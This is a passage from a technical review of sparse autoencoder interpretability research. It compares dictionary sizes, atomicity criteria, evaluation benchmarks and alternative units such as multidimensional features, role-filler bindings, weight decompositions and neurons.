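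The two accounts agree on more than the table suggests, since Peng and colleagues would also regard the Einstein latent as a molecule. In their 2,048-entry dictionary, the "ab" latent is 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", much as the Einstein latent includes "words starting with a capital E". The accounts differ over why such latents form and how to get rid of them. The number of active latents stayed near 43 as Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew. If GPT-2 combines more than about 43 atoms at once, the atomic theory predicts compound latents at every dictionary size, and predicts that they would split into atoms if more latents could be active.

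To test this, one could retrain the 49,152-entry GPT-2 dictionary at an L0 of 100 or 200, for example, and then train a new meta-SAE on it. If the theory is right, "German" and "science" should become separate latents that are active alongside the Einstein latent, and the meta-SAE should explain little more variance than it would for unrelated directions. If the Einstein latent still decomposes as before, a shortage of active latents did not cause the decomposition.

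Some evidence supports the atomic prediction. For 22 latents that detect words starting with "a" or with "a" and a second letter, the median cosine between directions fell from 0.144 in the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. But the larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dictionary size from that of the number of active latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found that a meta-SAE explains more of ordinary dictionaries as they grow to 36,864 latents. This fits both the atomic and molecular accounts, since the molecular one also predicts many compounds at intermediate sizes.

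### How much rests on the right sparsity

The theorems assume that the SAE allows exactly as many active latents as the model has active atoms, a number nobody knows for a real model. In the simulations, a somewhat wrong number did limited harm, but the main experiments don't keep the number of active latents constant. When Peng and colleagues retrained three of the smaller dictionaries for each model with 128 active latents and compared them with the same larger dictionaries as before, persistence fell in five of the six cases. For the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, it fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. So the change that brought the parent latents back also made many latents in small dictionaries less persistent.

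Peng and colleagues cite a proposal to find the right number by choosing the sparsity at which the learned directions overlap least. This may work as a training recipe, but low overlap would not then be evidence for atoms, because the researchers would have selected for it.

Another limit is that the stitching and meta-SAE experiments used the residual streams of models that predict the next token. Many of the parts that meta-SAEs found, such as "verbs in the imperative", are about grammar and position, which may matter less in an embedding model built for search. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next test.

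### Scoring candidate atoms

Another approach is to define atoms first and then score candidates against the definition. In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) require atoms to reconstruct every activation with only a few active at a time, and to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

They don't use the ordinary measure of angle, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. One can stretch or rotate a model's activations and adjust the later computation to compensate, and the model's outputs stay the same while the angles change. Their replacement weights the inner product by the directions themselves,

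$$\langle \mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j \rangle = \mathbf{d}_i^{\top}(\mathbf{D}\mathbf{D}^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\mathbf{D}$ is the matrix of all the candidate atoms. In practice they estimate the weighting from a large sample of activations.

They then score candidates in two ways. Faithfulness is the variance explained. Stability measures whether different combinations remain distinguishable. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two candidates and $K$ is the largest number active at once, then no two combinations can produce the same activation as long as

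$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

For 40 active units the limit is 0.013, which is less than the typical overlap between random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Because the strict condition is hard to meet, Hu and colleagues replace both maxima with the values at a given quantile and report the highest quantile, $q^*$, at which the relaxed condition holds.

They applied both scores to three language models, using activations on about 20,000 names of people, places and other entities.

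| Candidate units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of existing SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Their own SAEs' latents | 99.9% | 99.85% |

Neurons rebuild activations perfectly, since the activations are lists of neuron values. Neurons are perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, so their low stability must come from the modified inner product and the number of neurons active at once. The low faithfulness of the existing SAEs reflects a mismatch in training data as well as a defect. Other researchers had trained those SAEs on general text, whereas Hu and colleagues trained their own on the kind of activations used for scoring.

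Memorisation could also explain the near-perfect scores. A dictionary with one latent for each training example would have a faithfulness of 100%. It would use one latent at a time, so $K$ would be 1, the limit on overlap would be 1, and its stability would be perfect. Each latent would respond to a single name, so it would look monosemantic. Hu and colleagues found that high faithfulness appears only when the dictionary is large enough for the amount of data, and interpret this as the point at which the dictionary can hold all the atoms. Memorisation would produce the same pattern. Scoring the dictionaries on names left out of training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

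*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by four of the same researchers, extended the scores to more models and data, including image generators. Its preferred SAE lets a latent take negative as well as positive values once it passes a threshold. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, this SAE scored 97% on faithfulness and 99.8% on stability, compared with 89% and 39% for a TopK SAE and 76% and 67% for a published dictionary with about 65,000 latents. Across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE design, more stable dictionaries also tended to have latents that evaluators judged more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This is some evidence that stability measures something useful, though it comes from the group that proposed the stability score.

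Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with HowNet, a Chinese project in which experts describe concepts using a list of basic meanings called sememes. Only about 1% of the sememes corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six. Combining atoms helped mainly because together they covered more of a sememe's words, and sememes with more words needed more atoms. The atoms thus seem to divide a category into smaller groups of members, rather than represent general properties that several concepts share. Peng and colleagues expect a large dictionary to have a latent for the category as well. The two theories of atoms therefore lead to rather different units, and high scores on Hu and colleagues' criteria don't show that a dictionary has recovered Peng and colleagues' parents.

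### Atomic for whom?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat atomicity as a requirement of explanation. They start from a set of concepts that someone wants to use in explaining a model and ask for one unit per concept. A unit is atomic if the explanation assigns credit to it directly, without dividing it further. From this they derive five criteria:

- no two units represent the same concept
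- every concept has a unit
- each unit represents only one concept
- no unit goes unused
- few units are active on any one input.

A dictionary with too few latents for the chosen concepts must omit or merge some of them, and one with too many must have duplicate or unused latents. The right size therefore depends on how fine the concepts are. "Einstein" can be atomic in an explanation of how a model answers questions about physicists, and a compound in an explanation of how it associates people with countries. Choosing concepts to suit the explanation avoids the problem of finding the model's own atoms, but means giving up the claim that there is one correct set.

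Zhang and Wang's measurements are also relevant to the recovery principle. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, and argue that errors about dominant latents distort explanations most. They surveyed hundreds of SAEs with about 4,000 to 128,000 latents and found that the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. Highly dominant latents were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate others.

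If dictionaries recover atoms in order of how common they are, the most common latents should be among the cleanest. But dominance is not the same as frequency, and most of these SAEs may have allowed too few active latents. If so, the molecular account would predict blends among the common latents. In GPT-2 Small, sparser dictionaries had higher dominance in 17 of 18 comparisons. One could test whether having too few active latents is the cause by raising their number, with the dictionary size held fixed, and checking whether the dominant latents become easier to interpret.

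## Does the choice of dictionary size matter for practical tasks?

Leask and colleagues recommend two ways forward. Researchers can keep looking for canonical units by different methods, or they can accept that the right units depend on the explanation, try SAEs of several widths on their task and use whichever works best. The second approach makes sense only if width affects performance on real tasks and the scores are good enough to show it.

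### Probing and removing concepts at eight sizes

Leask and colleagues ran two tests on their GPT-2 dictionaries. The first, sparse probing, checks whether a dictionary has latents for concepts that people have already labelled, such as a text's language or an Amazon review's sentiment. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from a single latent's value, then repeated this with the best 50 latents. Across eight datasets, they found the relationship between dictionary size and accuracy "complex and dataset dependent".

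Performance probably varies irregularly with dictionary size. If a larger dictionary splits a broad latent for positive reviews, it does worse when only one latent is used but can catch up when 50 are used. For a rare concept, the larger dictionary may do better even with one latent, because the smaller dictionary may have no latent for that concept.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others alone. It uses texts sorted into classes, and one classifier per class that reads the model's activations. To find the latents that matter most for a class, the method multiplies two numbers for each latent: how much more active it is on that class than on other texts, and how closely its decoder direction lines up with the classifier's weights. It then removes the highest-scoring latents and measures the effect on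 every classifier. If $D_{ij}$ is the drop in accuracy of classifier $j$ after removing the latents chosen for class $i$, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(D_{ij}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(D_{ij})$$

Suppose that removing the latents for each class lowers that class's classifier by 20 percentage points and the others by 5 on average. The score is then 15 points. (Leask and colleagues print the formula with accuracies instead of drops, which would give the best dictionaries the lowest scores, but their explanation fits the version above.)

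On two datasets, with up to 50 latents removed, the score generally fell as the dictionaries grew, though not at every step. Part of the fall may come from the fixed limit on removals. Fifty latents are 6.5% of the smallest dictionary and 0.05% of the largest, so if a concept's latents keep splitting, removing 50 covers less of the concept. This is a disadvantage for someone who can inspect only 50 latents, but it doesn't mean that the larger dictionary represents the concept less cleanly.

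The TPP score is also doubtful. In his audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin ran TPP five times on one dictionary with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. The score also fell as he trained the same dictionary for longer, which would mean that training makes a dictionary worse if the score measured quality. On synthetic data with known features, the correlation between the score and how well the decoder directions matched the true ones was almost zero when 10 latents were removed and 0.60 when 500 were. Chanin's audit didn't vary dictionary size, so it doesn't explain the GPT-2 trend, but the problems it found leave little reason to read the trend as a loss of quality.

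Sparse probing did better in the audit, especially a version that uses 113 datasets. For the version with five datasets and one latent, two runs had to differ by at least 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable. A curve for a single dataset is probably noisier, so some of the complexity Leask and colleagues saw may be due to chance.

### What improves with size in a larger benchmark

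*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better and had latents that a language model could describe more accurately. For most designs, however, they had more absorption and did worse at spurious correlation removal. In this test, a classifier has learned to use an unwanted cue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession, and researchers try to remove the cue by deleting a few latents.

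Matryoshka SAEs were the exception. Their absorption rose only slightly with dictionary size, and their results on spurious correlations generally improved. One would expect this if nested training keeps the general latents that other large dictionaries lose.

A fixed limit on deletions can't fully explain the decline in the other designs, because the decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents. But Chanin found that this test is unreliable too: with 10 latents deleted, a dictionary made of the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The absorption result, which his audit did not cover, is stronger evidence that larger size has a drawback. Karvonen and colleagues also trained every SAE on the same amount of text, so the larger dictionaries may have been further from their best performance.

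The number of active latents (L0) also matters. Latents were often more readable when fewer were active, while a higher L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Anyone choosing a dictionary for a task therefore has at least two settings to tune together, because the best size may depend on L0.

### Changing what GPT-2 associates with Tokyo

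The Tokyo and Paris edits in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* are a more concrete case for matching the units to the task. Swapping whole latents changed all four facts about Tokyo, while using a mix of meta-latents changed two. The experiment resembles RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about a city and leave its other facts alone. For the whole-latent swap, Bussmann and colleagues set the Tokyo latent to zero and gave the Paris latent the value it has on text about Paris, at every position in the prompt.

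The table gives the natural log of each answer's probability, so a value lower by 1 means a probability about 2.7 times smaller. The last column is for the mix of meta-latents that the researchers used to rebuild the Tokyo latent, which they then rescaled.

| Question about Tokyo | Answer | Unedited | Paris latent swapped in | Selected meta-latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | −11.15 | −19.30 | −12.29 |
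| | France | −16.93 | −9.99 | −13.27 |
| Language | Japanese | −9.56 | −14.14 | −12.21 |
| | French | −16.40 | −9.86 | −10.87 |
| Continent | Asia | −12.41 | −14.61 | −13.14 |
| | Europe | −14.85 | −13.31 | −14.38 |
| Currency | Yen | −11.20 | −13.24 | −13.27 |
| | Euro | −14.97 | −12.35 | −11.50 |

All of these probabilities are tiny. The highest in the table, for "Japanese" before any edit, is about 1 in 14,000. Bussmann and colleagues used probabilities because GPT-2 Small is poor at producing these facts when it generates text. The edits therefore change the ranking of a few words that the model would almost never choose, which is a much weaker result than making it write that people in Tokyo speak French.

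It is also unclear why Japan stays ahead in the last column, since that edit removed the meta-latent for references to Japan. The rebuilt latent keeps only the Romance-language meta-latent and one labelled "-i*o suffixes". The preference for Japan probably comes from the rest of the activation, which the edit doesn't change. Setting the Tokyo latent to zero and adding nothing would test this.

The researchers list one recipe for each outcome that their search of the meta-latents reached:

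| Answers that changed | Parts removed from Tokyo | Parts added from Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | None | "-us", French places, Romance languages, capital cities |
| Currency and language | Cities, names starting with T, Japan | Romance languages |
| Currency, language and country | The same three | "-us" |
| All four | The same three | French places |

Each of the four facts can change or stay the same, which gives 16 possible outcomes. The search reached five of them, including the one where nothing changes. Each row of the table adds one changed fact to those in the row above, so no combination of meta-latents changed the country without the language, or the language without the currency. RAVEL's standard example is to move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French, and no combination achieved the equivalent for Tokyo.

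The "-us" recipe is the hardest to explain. The suggested explanation, that Paris is the only major capital with that ending, is weak because "Paris" ends in "-is" and Bussmann and colleagues mention Damascus and Vilnius. The recipe also leaves out the meta-latent for cities, so nothing in it obviously refers to a capital. Adding the "-us" meta-latent to other cities would show whether it consistently points to France.

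The sample is too small to settle such questions. Bussmann and colleagues call their work an informal case study. They considered only Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, which they chose because the cities' names and attributes are all single tokens, and their full results cover one direction of one pair. The study also doesn't compare dictionary sizes directly, because the finer control came from a meta-SAE. If latents in smaller dictionaries resemble meta-latents, the same edits might work with a dictionary of about 3,000 latents. Running the edits with all eight GPT-2 dictionaries would more directly test the advice to choose size by task.

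### Concept matching in images

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared dictionary sizes on image models, because people have labelled large collections of images in detail. They used CUB, which contains photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two models, CLIP and DINOv2. The results below are for CLIP.

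For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues looked for up to three latents that together are active on the images with that attribute. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of the attribute's images that are found. If an attribute occurs in 100 images and the chosen latents are active on 80, of which 60 have the attribute, these shares are 75% and 60%, and F1 is 0.67. Larger untrained SAEs also score higher, because more latents give more chances of an accidental match, so the researchers subtracted the untrained SAE's score.

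A latent that matches an attribute well could still be responding to something that merely accompanies it, such as the bird's usual background. For the second test, the researchers therefore used an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, and checked the pairs. The score rises when the matched latents switch on after an edit adds their attribute and switch off after an edit removes it.

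| SAE design | Size with the best match, birds | Effect of size on the edit test, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Declines at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Best at 2,048, then level |
| TopK | 2,048 | Declines at larger sizes |
| JumpReLU | 4,096, the largest tried | Declines only at 4,096 |

The best dictionary size depends on the SAE design, the images and the test. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Choosing the size by matching score would therefore have led to a dictionary whose latents respond poorly when the attribute itself changes. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose together on birds but were nearly unrelated on everyday scenes.

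Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. The specific sizes probably don't transfer to language models, because 4,096 latents is large for their experiments but small for a language model. CUB has fewer than 12,000 images, which left few examples per latent in the larger dictionaries and may partly explain the decline.

### Can a near-random dictionary pass the same tests?

If latents that have learned little can score well, a high score is no reason to think that a dictionary has found real units, or that one size finds them better than another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents can score well by training SAEs with some parts held at random values, on Gemma 2 2B (with about 74,000 latents) and Llama 3 8B.

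One baseline kept the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. Another kept the encoder's directions random. A third, looser baseline let each decoder direction move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. For Gemma, the results include:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Editing facts about cities (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|
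| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near random | 79% | up to 0.78 |
| Decoder fully random | 58% | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder random | 60% | 0.63 |

The first column is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the second is for BatchTopK. A language model could also describe the near-random decoder's latents almost as well as the trained decoder's, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing current tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests and say it is not a verdict against SAEs.

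The close results come mostly from the loosest baseline, which is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 fixes 64% of a direction's squared length and leaves 36% free to learn, and the encoder trains without restriction. Latents with fully random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so those tests do detect something that training adds, but they can't distinguish a clean direction from one that is mostly noise.

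Probing is weaker still as a test of directions, because it uses only the latents' values and ignores the decoder. One-latent probing was 70% accurate both for the fully trained SAE and for one with a trained encoder and a random decoder. With a random encoder, it was 65% accurate. Karvonen and colleagues also got 65% on the same layer by probing the model's raw activation values without an SAE. Training the encoder therefore adds about five points, not much more than the 3.5 points that Chanin found are needed to tell two single runs apart.

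Dictionary size can distort these scores too. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, and the same correction would make the GPT-2 probing results easier to interpret. Their two tests gave far lower scores to untrained SAEs than to trained ones, so some tests pass this basic check. But a completely untrained SAE is easier to beat than one with a trained encoder and near-random directions.

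The researchers also ran a simulation with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. A dictionary could therefore do well on a task that depends on common features even if it has missed most of the rest.

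### Choosing by task

Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't show which size to use for a given task. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose a size either, because it fell with every increase in size in the GPT-2 dictionaries, so minimizing it would always mean choosing the largest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of work on SAEs as classifiers, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

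Testing on a task also means comparing an SAE with methods that don't use one, usually a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. For some tasks, these methods may be a better choice than an SAE of any size. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training data. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could also match SAEs at tasks such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, though it doesn't rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere.

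The DeepMind team later made this way of working a general programme. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and co-wrote the paper by Leask and colleagues, describes the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's statement of the programme, recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems researchers ultimately care about. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. Under this approach, it matters whether latents are atomic only if that changes the result.

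The approach depends on how well the proxy represents the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic response to the programme, raises Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable as people optimise for it. The TopK dictionaries of bird photographs are a small example, since the size that did best on matching did badly on edited images. A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing the size on some datasets and reporting results on others, with several training runs and a partly random dictionary for comparison. These steps make the choice more reliable for similar tasks, but they can't show that the same size will suit a different kind of task.

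Dictionary size is harder to choose for exploration, because a researcher searching a model for unexpected behaviour has no labelled examples to score a dictionary with. A dictionary that is too small may have no latent for the behaviour, while a larger one may split it across many latents. The DeepMind programme advises starting exploration in a setting that is likely to be useful, limiting the time spent on it and then validating any finding on a proxy task. But this validation happens after the researcher has chosen a dictionary, so it can't show what that dictionary missed. Searching several sizes, or a Matryoshka SAE that contains several, lowers the chance of missing something but gives the researcher more latents to inspect.

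## Which other units have been proposed in place of dictionary latents?

Leask and colleagues also recommend that the search for canonical units continue with different methods. Researchers have proposed features with several dimensions, words paired with their roles, pieces of a network's weights, and the neurons that SAEs were supposed to improve on. Another approach describes activations in plain language, without a list of units.

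### Features with more than one dimension

A latent adds a single direction, which suits a property that varies in degree. This suits the days of the week less well, since three made-up meta-latents could rebuild all seven days in a plane, and rotating the three gave an equally good set. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) avoids choosing between such sets by treating the whole shape as the feature. Roughly, a multidimensional feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

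If "blue" and "square" vary independently in strength, their combinations fill part of a plane, which splits into two ordinary features. A circle doesn't split this way because its coordinates depend on each other. A point at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, whose squares add up to 1, so knowing one coordinate determines the other except for its sign, whichever axes one chooses.

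The search for irreducible multidimensional features starts by grouping related SAE latents. It then tests whether the part of the activation that each group reconstructs is irreducible. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, this method found circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles to calculate with days and months. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, and two steps forward from Saturday lead back around to Monday. The circles also represent time as continuous, with positions between the days.

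An SAE can only approximate a circle with separate latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how many latents it would use. (A manifold here is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) The study models an activation as a sum of features, each with its own subspace:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i \mathbf{S}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

The columns of $\mathbf{S}_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$. $\mathbf{f}_i$ gives a position in that subspace and is zero on most inputs. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, SAEs with an L1 penalty could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

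A little geometry shows how slight the gain is. Space $n$ latents evenly around a circle of radius 1, and let every point use the two latents on either side of it. If the reconstruction is exact, the average L1 penalty is

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

which falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. The table uses the same penalty weight of 0.1 as the earlier comparison between compounds and missing features, in which a latent for a missing feature lowered the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurred. The last column shows how many times as common as the missing feature the circle has to be before another latent on the circle is the better use.

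| Latents on the circle | Average L1 penalty | Loss saved per added latent | Times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | | |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.0055 | 165 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.0005 | 1,700 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.00006 | 15,000 |

A circle therefore takes up a few latents quickly, but many only if it is very common. The ten weekday latents that Bussmann and Leask found in a 49,152-entry dictionary fit this pattern. A surface takes many more, about a thousand at the spacing where a curve needs 32. A large dictionary could keep lowering its error by representing a few common shapes more finely, so a falling error doesn't prove that it is still learning new features.

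Curved features also cause trouble for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives an example in *the world inside neural networks* from mountain car, a standard control task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Moving the activation in a straight line from one car position to another passed through regions where the model's output was garbled. Some lines crossed the activation for a different position, and the car jumped there.

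On the weekday circle, for example, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with a radius of 1. No weekday has an activation near there, so the later layers may never have received such an input.

A plane is easier to identify uniquely than the directions within it, because rotating the axes within the plane doesn't change the plane. An irreducible feature is also atomic in that it has no independent parts. But few examples are known, and a search that starts from an SAE's latents can miss whatever the SAE missed. Newer methods look for subspaces directly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, discusses one that gives a vision model's "rabbit" feature a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

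### Words paired with their roles

Adding up concepts loses their arrangement, as Wattenberg and Viégas showed with their duck and capybara example. They suggested that a network might bind concepts with an outer product, but found the evidence mixed. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a version of this idea on a wide range of networks.

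Their unit is a pair made up of a filler, such as the word "cats", and a role, such as the subject of the sentence. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product $\mathbf{f} \otimes \mathbf{r}$ is their outer product, written as a table of numbers. The tables for all the pairs are added, and a learned matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and offset $\mathbf{b}$ turn the total into an activation:

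$$\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{W}\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

In the simplest case, "cats" and "subject" are both $(1, 0)$, and "dogs" and "object" are both $(0, 1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences then have different tables, though they contain the same words:

$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

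McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, tests whether a trained network uses this structure. They train a second model, which has exactly the form of the formula above, to match the network's activations as closely as possible. They then feed the second model's activations to the rest of the original network and check whether its answers stay the same. Their first example is a small network that reverses lists of letters. All ten copies they trained reversed every unseen list correctly, so each copy's activation must contain both the letters and their positions.

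McCoy and colleagues report that the replacement changed behaviour little or not at all in three types of small network. They found the same structure in seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. In GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, the structure held for arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also edit representations predictably. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

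A close fit alone would be weak evidence. If every filler and every role were a one-hot vector, $\mathbf{W}$ could store a separate vector for each pair, and the formula would be a lookup table. "Cats as subject" and "cats as object" would then be unrelated units, as they could be in an SAE. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because the model would need a very large vocabulary of concepts. With 1,000 words and 10 roles, for example, it would need 10,000 vectors, one for each pair, instead of 1,010.

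Better evidence comes from combinations left out of training. When the sentences used to fit the formula contained "scientist" but never as the subject, the formula still gave good results for "scientist" in that role, a pair for which a lookup table would have no entry.

A meta-SAE could miss such parts for the same reason that it could miss "blue" in outer products of colours and shapes. Latents that it does not decompose may therefore still have parts.

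Fillers and roles do well on atomicity because the same parts recombine in new ways. They are also close to complete on the tasks tested, since the formula replaces the whole activation, but this is little evidence about ordinary text, where no one has a list of all the roles. They are not unique, because $\mathbf{W}$ can undo any reversible change to the filler and role vectors, so only the pattern of combination can be identified, not the vectors. Researchers also have to propose the roles before fitting the formula, and a different set might fit equally well.

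### Pieces of the weights

Directions, planes and role-filler pairs all describe activations. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed taking apart a network's weights instead. The method, called parameter decomposition, looks for pieces that add up exactly to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input. A later version uses the simplest possible pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

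$$\mathbf{W} = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = \sum_c (\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

Training also estimates which pieces each input needs and removes the others by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. Early tests used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance.

The data determine which division of the weights needs fewer pieces per input. Suppose that $\mathbf{W}$ copies two numbers unchanged and that only one of them is above zero on any input. $\mathbf{W}$ can be divided into a piece for each number or a piece for each diagonal direction, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first division needs one piece per input, and the second needs both. If the two numbers were always equal, the diagonal division would need only one piece.

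This looks like the problem that made SAEs prefer "blue square" to "blue" and "square", but weight pieces are harder to merge. Suppose that a piece reads 1 from a blue square and 0 from a blue circle, a red square and a red circle, so that it can be removed on those three without any effect. In the grid of coloured shapes, the activations satisfy

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{blue square}} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{red circle}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{blue circle}} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{red square}}$$

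The piece's reading is a plain product, so it has to be the same on both sides. A piece for blue squares would read 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so no such piece exists. An SAE's encoder can make the distinction because it subtracts an offset and sets negative values to zero. The protection against such pieces holds only if all four combinations occur. If everything blue were square, a single piece for blue squares would work.

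The pieces are complete by construction for the weights they divide, an advantage over SAEs, whose reconstructions always leave some error. Whether the pieces are unique and atomic depends on the inputs, because mechanisms that always work together can end up in one piece, and on how the method weighs simplicity against the number of pieces in use. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam expects the approach to be most useful for attention modules and doesn't expect any single method to cover a whole network.

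### The return to neurons

The case for SAEs began with neurons that seemed to have no single meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the best-known examples had been misread. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made some of those examples famous.

One proposed unit is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector for V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified on 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

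The negative examples matter because people can usually find something that a list of objects has in common. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives the made-up example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, which all come from Italy. A description found this way should be tested on new inputs, and the V shape correctly predicts both the pool table and the snail.

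Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to two other causes, architecture and what he calls recursive generalization. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data but modern architectural improvements, 99% to 100% were. In recursive generalization, a neuron's meaning branches out during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

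He gives a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and he counts each side, or pole, separately.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| One main role, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related roles | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

The Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7%. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance explains little of the difference. Much of it may come from a change of method, because the 2023 project scored automatic explanations with the tools of the time, while the new figure is the share of neurons with one main meaning.

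The 90% figure also depends on how one counts. A neuron whose two poles do unrelated things counts as two clean units, and Cammarata says the figure varies with how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. He regards the number as a rough guide.

### Testing neurons by what they do

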